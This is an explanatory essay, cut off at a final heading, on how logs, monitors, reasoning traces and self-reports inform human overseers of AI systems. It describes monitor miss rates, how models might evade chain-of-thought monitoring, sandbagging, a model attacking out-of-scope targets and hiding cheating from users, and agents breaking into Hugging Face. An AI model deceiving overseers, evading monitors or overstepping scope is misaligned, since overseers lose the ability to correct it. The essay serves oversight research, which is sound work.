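# Information channels between AI systems and human overseers, and how they affect oversight

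## What overseers are told, and how much they can oversee

Human oversight of artificial intelligence has become a practical concern because AI systems now help to read head scans, screen job applicants, dose insulin and write software, and many of them act for long stretches without a person directing them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns particular people to monitor a system and to intervene when professional judgment, fixed criteria or the law calls for it. It judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so signing off every case is not effective oversight if the harmful cases are approved too. Oversight is also a legal duty in the European Union, where the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers of high-risk systems to supply them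 in a form that lets people understand their limits, monitor their operation and notice anomalies.

An *overseer* is a person responsible for checking an AI system and able to correct or stop it, such as a programmer who approves the system's commands one at a time or a safety officer who studies a month of hospital records. Both rely on logs, summaries, alerts and explanations rather than seeing the system work directly. A *channel* is any route by which such information reaches an overseer. Since many channels carry more than anyone can read, developers often add a *monitor*, which is a program, frequently another AI model, that reads a channel and flags cases.

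Some writers separate oversight from control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or during use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for governance and for detecting and remedying failures afterward. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, count informed control as part of oversight, so their wider usage covers an overseer who can stop a system as well as study it.

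### Kinds of channel

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works in a loop towards a goal. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" for any record generated by using an agent, from prompts and reasoning to tool outputs, timestamps and error codes. This definition is convenient for engineers, but it groups together records that overseers have reason to keep separate.

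Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern and issued a command to delete the matches, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The *action* was the delete command. *Written reasoning*, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Here it might have shown where the agent took "old branches" to include the shared ones. A *self-report* is a system's own statement about its confidence, state, actions or mistakes. In this case it might have been "I have removed the old branches", which would be true but would not help an overseer spot the problem. *Internal measurements*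 are readings of the numerical activity inside the model. Researchers often take them with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise one kind of content in that activity. A probe might have detected a doubt that the agent never put into words.

Written material can also change before it reaches the reader. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides what an observer can see into four tiers: the internal computation, the raw reasoning text, a processed version (such as a summary released by the provider), and the explanation in the user's interface. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortion. A summary may omit hedges, false starts and self-corrections that could have helped a monitor judge how sure the model was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it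 was. An explanation for users may sacrifice some fidelity for clarity or persuasion. Li and colleagues ran experiments only on the internal computation and the raw text, so their claims about what summaries and explanations lose are plausible but still need to be measured.

Channels also differ in who produces the information. An agent produces its own *trace*, the record of steps, actions and explanations that it shows its user. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes an alternative in which the agent runs in an isolated environment while separate software records the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts. Among runs that passed all their tests, the recordings showed activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and reads of the grading files in 7%, neither of which an overseer could have learned from the test results alone.

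The agent's own account can still be useful. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes structured records in which agents note their reasons. It acknowledges that these notes are self-reports, and that an agent may construct a coherent story afterwards or fill the fields with plausible but empty text. It defends them partly by analogy, since auditors rely on case notes that doctors write themselves, and partly by describing how to check them against independent records. For example, if an agent reports that it ruled out a fault in DNS, the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses, an independent record should contain some DNS checks.

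An overseer's information can be partly independent of the system it oversees. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's prose or the outputs of its tools. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not talk the monitor into a bad decision. The agent still writes the commands, but a command has to do something when it runs, which leaves the agent less room to argue its case than a paragraph of justification would.

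When overseers receive information depends partly on the channel and partly on how they use it. An approval request arrives before an action, a live display during it, and an audit afterwards. Chain of thought can give early warning if overseers read it promptly, because, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes, intent often surfaces in reasoning before any external action reflects it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, includes a legal overview that distinguishes between approving outputs, monitoring them with the power to intervene, and examining them after somebody contests a result; monitoring may cover every output or only a sample.

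Slower channels can reveal problems that are hard to see in single outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs before harm occurs, from systemic oversight, in which developers study aggregate behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. They also include a compliance layer for people who enforce regulations and contracts. Unequal treatment of two groups of applicants, for example, may become visible only across a thousand decisions. However, slower channels have a longer *detection delay*, the time between the start of a fault and the moment someone able to act knows of it.

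### Misses, false alarms and misplaced trust

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, a search for cues that point to trouble among many that do not. The information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Two rates describe how well such a check performs. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful or wrong actions it catches, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions it flags. Judging a check requires both rates, because one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

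Anthropic's monitor shows the trade-off in a working product. It has two stages, a fast filter tuned to err towards blocking and a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic measured these rates itself, using 10,000 tool calls by its employees for the false-alarm rate but only 52 real dangerous actions for the miss rate. It collected those 52 from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone or something flagged it later. The set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate may well be higher.

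In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the monitor took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. More data about the command would not have helped much in these cases, because the monitor had misinterpreted the user's request.

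People who work with a monitor also risk *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard research definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the system.

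*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) tested software that alerts prescribers to mistakes. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a real mistake, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. A monitor therefore also affects the cases it does not flag, because people take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. The AI Act requires that overseers be in a position to remain aware of automation bias.

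### Capacity, demand and the gap

How much can a given overseer handle? Chan and colleagues supply the vocabulary. They write about one setting, the automation of AI research itself, but their terms carry over to others. An actor has oversight of a process to the extent that the actor understands it and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-generated outputs for errors. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the process needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to achieve oversight, and it includes both the expertise to understand the process and the resources for exercising control, such as staff time and monitoring tools. The *oversight gap* is the difference between demand and the oversight that people actually achieve:

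oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Capacity is not part of the subtraction. It limits how much oversight people can achieve, but an organisation can leave some or all of it unused. Chan and colleagues decline to say how much oversight is enough, because actors weigh safety against cost and speed differently. They focus on what raises or lowers demand for oversight.

Automation can raise or lower both the need for oversight and people's capacity to provide it. It can free researchers from routine work, which gives them time to review, although they may spend that time building more capable systems. It can also supply better monitoring tools, and if AI systems come to make fewer errors than people, less oversight is needed. But automated researchers can produce more experiments and code per day, all of which need review, and a company that employs fewer people has fewer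 reviewers. Those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge of a code base that lets them notice problems.

Chan and colleagues observe that AI systems leave extensive logs, chains of thought and internal readings, which make their work easier to audit than the same work by humans. This advantage deserves suspicion, because *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same material as dense, lengthy, rapidly generated, and scattered over components that can change or disappear. It argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only "if the human can independently see into the loop". Records add to oversight capacity when someone can understand them in the time available. When agents produce work faster than people can review it, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the condition oversight saturation, which can persist unnoticed long before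 a failure exposes it.

Chan and colleagues propose measuring each quantity separately. To gauge capacity, a company can instruct an AI system to sabotage its research in a controlled test and count how often its checks catch the attempt. Time-tracking software can show how many hours staff spend on oversight. A list of the actions that AI systems may take without approval gives some indication of demand, as does a count of real attempts at subversion. The most direct measure of the gap is the share of AI-generated work that later turns out to be defective, broken down by how much oversight it received. The paper reports no data from these measurements.

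Chan and colleagues mention financial cost and negligence as reasons an organisation might leave capacity unused. Langer and colleagues give a more general explanation in their report. An effective overseer needs power over the system, access to the relevant facts and fitting intentions, but a channel can supply only the facts.

Claude Code's approval prompts show that people can have the power to review an AI's commands without reviewing them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single command. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of careless review. In a controlled study, however, the company had a research vendor replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated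 monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code. Still, all of them could see the command and refuse it. Fatigue from repeated prompts probably explains part of the result.

Even people who do check an AI's work can miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent whose work was correct, visibly broken, or defective in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault or misread evidence that did. The paper therefore distinguishes perceived oversight (how vigilant people feel), behavioural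 oversight (what they do) and effective oversight (whether they can find and fix the problem).

### One reviewer and a thousand actions

A constructed example shows how much oversight depends on information, even when reviewers have none of these weaknesses. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. One reviewer can carefully read 50 actions a day and judges each one correctly.

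With no information about where to look, the reviewer picks 50 at random. That is 5% of the total, so on average the reviewer catches 5% of the harmful actions, or 0.5 a day. On roughly six days out of ten, the reviewer catches none.

A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 4% flags 8 of the 10 harmful actions and about 40 of the 990 harmless ones. The reviewer can read all 48 and catch the 8 harmful ones. Without a monitor, the reviewer would have to read 800 randomly chosen actions a day to catch 8. A worse monitor, with 60% detection and 20% false alarms, flags 6 harmful actions and 198 harmless ones. The reviewer can read only 50 of these 204, about a quarter, and so catches about 1.5 harmful actions.

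In general, if a monitor flags *F* cases, *H* of them harmful, and the reviewer can read *C* cases, the expected number of harmful cases caught is *H* when *F* is no larger than *C*, and *H* × *C*/*F* otherwise. The table applies this rule to some variations, including the rates Anthropic measured for its own monitor.

| How the reviewer's cases are chosen | Flagged | Read | Harmful actions caught |
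|---|---|---|---|
| At random | none | 50 | 0.5 |
| 80% detection, 4% false alarms | 48 | 48 | 8 |
| 60% detection, 20% false alarms | 204 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 60% detection, 4% false alarms | 46 | 46 | 6 |
| 100% detection, 20% false alarms | 208 | 50 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic's fast filter (93.4%, 8.5%) | 93 | 50 | 5 |
| Anthropic's full pipeline (83%, 0.4%) | 12 | 12 | 8.3 |

False alarms do most of the damage here. Give the worse monitor perfect detection and the catch rises only from 1.5 to 2.4; cut its false alarms to 4% instead, and the catch is 6. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate fills the reviewer's day. Anthropic's fast filter misses fewer dangerous actions than its full pipeline does and would still leave this reviewer with a smaller catch. (The transfer is only an illustration. In Claude Code the monitor blocks actions itself, and turns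 to a person only after repeated blocks.)

The arithmetic assumes that an overloaded reviewer picks among the flagged cases at random. A monitor that ranked them by suspicion could do better. The arithmetic also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful action they read, which has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. If the reviewer recognised harmful actions only as often as Anthropic's testers did, the 8 would fall to about 1. That is surely too pessimistic for a reviewer who knows that a case has been flagged, but it indicates how much the result depends on the reviewer as well as the channel.

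### Five views and three disputes

Researchers and developers disagree about which information overseers should rely on and how often overseers should be asked to act. Some want the operator fully informed, because people cannot correct problems they cannot see. Others would prioritize the model's written reasoning, since it can reveal an intention before the model acts on it. Others would have the system report its own doubts and errors, which it may detect before anyone else does. Those who distrust these self-reports prefer evidence that the system does not write itself, such as independent recordings and internal measurements. Those who consider human attention the scarce resource would ask overseers to act less often, and only in cases that need judgment.

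These views differ on whether a model's written reasoning matches what it does, whether more detail helps people find errors, and how soon and how often information must reach overseers to be useful.

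## The case for keeping the operator fully informed

An operator who knows what a system is doing, why it is doing it and what it predicts will happen next should catch more of its mistakes and supervise more of its work at once. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed this view through work on aircraft and remote vehicles, long before anyone had to supervise a language model. They also tested it in experiments, and European law now requires that operators have similar information.

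### Supervisory control and situation awareness

When a machine does most of a task, the person's job changes from doing the task to supervising it. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, made this arrangement a field of study called *supervisory control*. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, Bhaskara explains that the person gives an agent commands, watches what it does, receives feedback and decides what to command next. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank ranked systems on a scale from those where the person does everything to those that decide everything themselves. Systems higher on the scale leave the person less work but more machine behaviour to keep track of.

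In Mica Endsley's theory of *situation awareness* (1995), an operator has to perceive the relevant elements of a situation, understand what they mean together, and project what will happen next. A fighter pilot might perceive three enemy aircraft, understand from their spacing and location what they are trying to do, and project whether they will attack. Each step depends on the one before, so a pilot who misses one of the aircraft is likely to misjudge the attack.

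Someone who supervises an agent needs this awareness twice over, because they have to follow both the world and the agent's plans for it.

### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, turned Endsley's theory into a list of what an interface should show. Their model has three levels:

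- **Level 1, basic information:** the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- **Level 2, reasoning:** why the agent proposes those actions, and the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3, projection:** the consequences it predicts, the likelihood of success, and how uncertain those predictions are.

The programming agent that tried to delete branches from a shared server shows how the levels differ. Level 1 would contain the delete command and the goal of cleaning up. Level 2 would contain the agent's assumption that "old branches" included the shared ones. Level 3 would contain the prediction that colleagues would lose those branches too. A user who did not understand the command might still have stopped the agent after seeing that prediction.

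The levels in Endsley's theory build on each other, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate kinds of information that an operator may or may not need. They suggest that an operator short of time could decide well from the proposed action and projected outcome, without the reasoning. Nobody had tested that suggestion when Bhaskara reviewed the field three years later.

For Chen and colleagues, the aim of transparency is *calibrated trust*, where people accept an agent's recommendations when they are right and override them when they are wrong. An experiment therefore has to measure both. They do not expect transparency to make people trust a system more, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable on rough ground should trust it less there. They also predicted that operators with more to read would have a higher workload, although software could offset some of it by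 calculating projections for them.

### What happened when operators saw more

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with help from an agent, which recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different level of transparency in each block. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

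At the lowest level, participants saw only the plan. At the middle level, they also saw the agent's reasoning, including how speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities influenced its choice. At the highest level, the interface also showed uncertainties, with notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

Bhaskara reports the accuracy figures. The percentages for the lowest level in this table come from subtracting the gains she gives. The last column combines the two rates, weighted for five missions with a correct recommendation and three with a wrong one.

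| What participants saw | Accepted a correct plan | Rejected a wrong plan | Right decisions per 8 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

The share of wrong plans that participants accepted fell from 45% to 19%. Information about reasoning helped them accept good plans and reject bad ones, while information about uncertainty helped mainly with the bad ones. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time, although Chen and colleagues had predicted one. Together, these results are very encouraging for anyone who wants one person to supervise more machines.

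However, the conditions favoured the operators. The agent's recommendations could be wrong, but the information explaining them was always accurate. Participants who rejected the first plan also had a backup ready, so they did not need to work out an alternative. The agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, an error rate that keeps people alert. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that automation bias becomes more likely as a system becomes more reliable, because it is then reasonable for people to turn their attention elsewhere.

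Other experiments support giving operators the agent's reasoning more clearly than they support adding further information. Bhaskara reviewed five studies that varied transparency, including the one above. In one by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while an agent recommended route changes. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When the interface also showed how old the fog report was, the improvement largely disappeared. The age was relevant, but participants had no clear way to judge how much weight to give an hour-old report.

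Selkowitz and colleagues ran the only one of the five studies that measured situation awareness directly. They paused a simulation and asked participants about a robotic squad member's status, reasoning and likely future. Participants who saw predicted outcomes understood the robot's reasoning and future better than participants who saw less. Those who also saw uncertainty information had no detectable advantage, although the same kind of information had helped Mercado's participants.

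The average benefit of transparency is probably moderate. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* cites earlier work by the same team in which higher transparency improved the accuracy of people's use of automation by 0.43 standard deviations. The evidence is also fairly thin. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covered 17 controlled experiments.

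"Fully informed" is therefore best read as having usable answers to all three questions (what, why and what next). More data on the screen does not always provide them. Whether the same holds for people who read the long traces of AI agents is a separate dispute.

### How many robots can one person run?

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, gave this question a simple answer. A robot can work unattended for a certain time before its performance drops below an acceptable level. This is its *neglect time*, *N*. The operator then needs some *interaction time*, *I*, to understand the robot's situation and give it new instructions. While one robot works unattended, the operator has *N* minutes for others, which is enough for *N*/*I* of them. Counting the first robot as well gives

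robots per operator = *N*/*I* + 1

If a robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, one person can run 20/4 + 1 = 6 robots. If clearer information cuts the 4 minutes to 2, that person can run 20/2 + 1 = 11. The robots themselves haven't changed, so the increase directly measures how much the information could be worth.

The formula leaves out the time that robots spend waiting. A robot may need help while the operator is busy with another, or before the operator has noticed. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied operators of unmanned aircraft, extended the formula by adding a *waiting time*, *W*, to the interaction time:

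robots per operator = *N*/(*I* + *W*) + 1

| Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 4 min | none | 6 |
| 20 min | 2 min | none | 11 |
| 20 min | 4 min | 4 min | 3.5 |
| 20 min | 2 min | 4 min | 4.3 |
| 20 min | 2 min | 2 min | 6 |

Four minutes of waiting cuts the original 6 robots to 3.5. It also shrinks the benefit of clear explanations, because halving the interaction time now adds less than one robot. Cutting the wait by two minutes would help exactly as much as cutting the interaction by two minutes, so it matters whether the operator can tell which robot needs attention. (Counting all waiting this way is cautious. It makes sense when the operator spends those minutes working out what is going on, but is too harsh when a robot simply queues while the operator does useful work on another.)

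*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports that operators spent time repeatedly checking an aircraft's health during a mission. They had to compare the displayed readings with the manufacturer's checklist, a task that relied heavily on memory. The researchers tested a modified display that marked faults in orange and red, which could shorten both the check and the time before anyone notices a fault. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017) cites an estimate by Cummings that one operator can manage about four or five highly automated vehicles.

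### Where software agents differ from robots

The formula assumes that interaction time doesn't depend on how long the operator has been away. This is plausible for a vehicle that needs a new destination, because the operator can ignore most of what it did on the way. It is less plausible for a programming agent that has worked alone for five hours, because somebody has to review all the code it wrote in that time.

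Suppose that review takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time the agent worked, so that *I* = *rN*. The neglect time then cancels out:

robots per operator = *N*/(*rN*) + 1 = 1/*r* + 1

With 4 minutes of review for every 20 minutes of work, *r* is 0.2 and one person can supervise 6 agents. If each agent works for five hours and then needs an hour of review, one person can still supervise only 6. Longer autonomy gives the operator longer breaks between reviews but does not let them supervise more agents. They can do that only if each hour of work needs less review, and better information is one way to achieve this. If a clear account of what the agent did and why halves the review time, one person can supervise 11 agents. On this point, the case for informing the operator is stronger for software than it was for robots.

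Neglect time is well defined only if somebody can tell when performance has become unacceptable. A robot stuck in a ditch stops making progress, but a programming agent with a mistaken idea may keep producing code that passes its tests, like code containing the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted. The agent can also do lasting damage in seconds, so its safe neglect time is close to zero for some actions and hours long for others, and an average of the two would be useless for planning.

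The formula also assumes that each robot needs help independently of the others. Software agents often run on the same model and share a code base, so a single faulty update may cause dozens of them to need help at once. Waiting times then rise sharply, and an operator who can keep up on an ordinary day may have far too little capacity.

The formula's main limitation is that it counts how many robots an operator can keep working, but not how many mistakes the operator catches. Interaction time might fall from 4 minutes to 2 because the operator understands the robot sooner, or because they have stopped reading and approve whatever appears. The formula gives 11 robots in either case. Mercado's experiment is valuable because it measured right and wrong decisions as well as response time. Anyone who uses the formula to set staffing levels for AI agents would need to measure right and wrong decisions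 too.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the system's output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Most of these abilities are forms of knowledge, and the powers to override and stop a system are of little use to an overseer who cannot tell when to use them.

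The Act gives far less guidance on how overseers should get this knowledge. In the report by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the Act contains few specifications for technical design. The provider, usually the developer, decides which oversight measures to build in and which to leave to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must then assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Lauber-Rönsberg lists oversight of more autonomous agents as an open question. A provider could comply by displaying all three levels of transparency, or argue that something much simpler is proportionate.

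These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

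Because legislators support keeping overseers informed, companies will soon have to show what their overseers can know and do. To do that, they need a more precise idea of effective oversight than the Act provides. Legislators' support is not evidence, however, that informed overseers perform better.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a team from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, offer one. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

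- **Causal power:** they can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives them only the appearance of a choice.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which risks are present, which interventions are available and what each would do.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention and a clear head.
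- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risks, with due regard for other interests.

Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition under which a person is morally responsible for an outcome when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." A company that gives an overseer a stop button but no usable information has therefore not made that person morally responsible, even if the job description assigns them responsibility.

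Overseers have epistemic access if they know enough about a situation to reduce the risk, even if they are unsure or ignorant about parts of it. How much they need to know varies with the setting, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the thresholds open. This makes the definition widely applicable, but hard to use to judge whether a particular overseer has epistemic access.

Their list of 16 factors that help or hinder oversight shows how easily an overseer's knowledge can fail. Of these, 14 affect epistemic access and 5 affect causal power. Only 4 of the 14 concern the design of the system, such as explanations of its outputs or a tool that selects which outputs to review. The other 10 concern the person and the workplace, including training, expertise, exhaustion and time pressure, and designers can't address them by improving the display.

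Gaube and colleagues divide effective oversight into three increasingly demanding forms. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, the person also has to recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In *synergy*, the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which requires the person to leave good outputs alone as well as correct bad ones. Mercado's table includes correct plans that participants rejected, so it measures progress towards synergy.

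Gaube and colleagues also ask whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether a suitable action is feasible at that moment, given its cost, effort and risk. An air traffic controller might understand a problem perfectly and still have no safe way to switch the system off with aircraft in the air. Better information cannot make the shutdown safe, but it can give the controller more time to find another option.

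### Bainbridge's objection

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that supervising a machine erodes the skill needed to supervise it. Operators who only watch stop practising the task, but are still expected to take over when the automation fails, which is often when the task is hardest. Bainbridge warned that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned by doing the work manually, and that their successors would lack those skills.

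The objection applies directly to AI. Gaube and colleagues say a central dilemma is that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. They cite, among other evidence, a 2025 study of the risk of deskilling in doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. They add that people are poorly suited to watching passively for long periods. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Even with a perfect display, this person could fail because they would lack self-control in the sense defined above.

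Transparency can partly protect an operator's judgment. An operator who sees an agent's reasons and predictions, and later finds out what happened, can learn from each case. But reading a route plan or a piece of code doesn't give the same practice as writing one, and an operator who never does the work may gradually lose the ability to tell a sound reason from a merely plausible one.

The stronger reply is to deliberately maintain overseers' skills. Gaube and colleagues call for sustained investment in training. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who met system errors during training became better at spotting them later. They also suggest that overseers form their own view before seeing the system's output, to prevent anchoring, where a person who has seen the system's answer pays more attention to evidence that fits it. This should also give overseers regular practice at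 the task, which Bainbridge thought they would lose. Overseers also need to stay engaged. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and research on job design to argue that overseers are more likely to have fitting intentions when their work is more motivating and satisfying.

These remedies answer Bainbridge's argument only if employers give up capacity that better information was supposed to create. If forming their own view first raises operators' time per robot from 2 minutes back to 4, each operator in the example can supervise only 6 robots again, not 11. A company that has already cut its staff because it expected 11 will find that hard to accept.

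## The case for reading the model's written reasoning

Operators in Mercado's experiment made better decisions when they could see why an agent preferred a plan, but those explanations were always accurate, and a language model's are not guaranteed to be. A language model writes out a chain of thought, usually in ordinary language. People who favour reading it argue that a model cannot do some hard tasks without putting part of its plan there, where a monitor can see it.

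### Intentions behind ambiguous actions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the most capable model the company has broadly released, judges that a monitor could catch most highly destructive acts from the record of actions alone. Misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake is harder to catch. The card's example is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly at a task. A model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous skills may lack the skills or may be failing on purpose. The wrong answers could look the same in both cases, and only the model's written reasoning might differ.

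The card also includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises and checked whether it attacked targets outside their scope. In a group of runs where such attacks were more likely, the model's reasoning considered the scope every time, yet it often attacked outside targets anyway. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases its reasoning identified the messages as automated. An overseer who saw only the commands would know that the agent had overstepped. The reasoning also rules out two innocent explanations, that the agent forgot the limits or that it believed a person had agreed. (Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the exercise was simulated, which it was, so the attacks are weaker evidence of what the model would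 do to real targets.)

A model's reasoning can also reveal more than the model tells its user. AISI tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the news site Forkast, the model frequently played down or left out cheating in its summaries for users, while calling the same strategies cheating in its chain of thought. AISI found that, for this model, monitors that saw only actions were significantly less reliable than monitors that read the reasoning.

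The most prominent test case is a July 2026 incident in which nobody was reading the agents' reasoning. During an evaluation, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report OpenAI's view that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. This view deserves only modest weight because OpenAI was judging its own product after the event.

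### Why a model has to write things down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from competing AI companies and outside organisations, gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. Models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard enough tasks, and they tend to write it out even when they don't have to. The first reason is stronger because it rests on how the models compute, whereas the tendency might change with the next round of training.

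Most language models are *transformers*, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the model passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers, each of which can do only a limited amount of work. A layer can draw on what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. But a result that first appears near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the stack allows, the model has to spread it over several passes and carry the intermediate results in text.

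Suppose a model can work through at most 10 steps of a plan without writing anything down. To complete a 30-step plan, it has to stop at least twice and record its progress. A monitor that reads those notes sees parts of the plan that the model had to write down. If a new design raises the limit to 30 steps, the model can complete the same plan without notes, and the monitor is no longer guaranteed to see any of it. Researchers call the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps its *opaque serial depth*. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal that developers report this depth for each model, with outside verification, because some newer designs pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so need less text.

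Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested the argument experimentally in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguished reasoning that a model uses to compute its answer from reasoning that rationalises an answer it has already reached. Earlier studies had found models leaving an improper influence, such as a hint, out of their reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues repeated those set-ups but made the bad behaviour harder, so that the model had to reason its way through it. The models then revealed the behaviour in their written reasoning, and learned to hide it only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

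The argument about transformers is only part of the argument for oversight, which depends on four claims: severe harm requires long planning, long planning must pass through text, the text is readable, and a monitor will recognise the harm in it. Much ordinary damage doesn't require long planning. The programming agent that issued a command to delete branches on a shared server needed no elaborate plan, and its reasoning might have contained nothing more than a search pattern. The argument that a model must write out its reasoning is much more convincing for a sabotage campaign that takes hundreds of steps. Even then, models need written reasoning for fewer tasks as they improve, and OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more without it than its predecessors could.

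### Early evidence from coding agents

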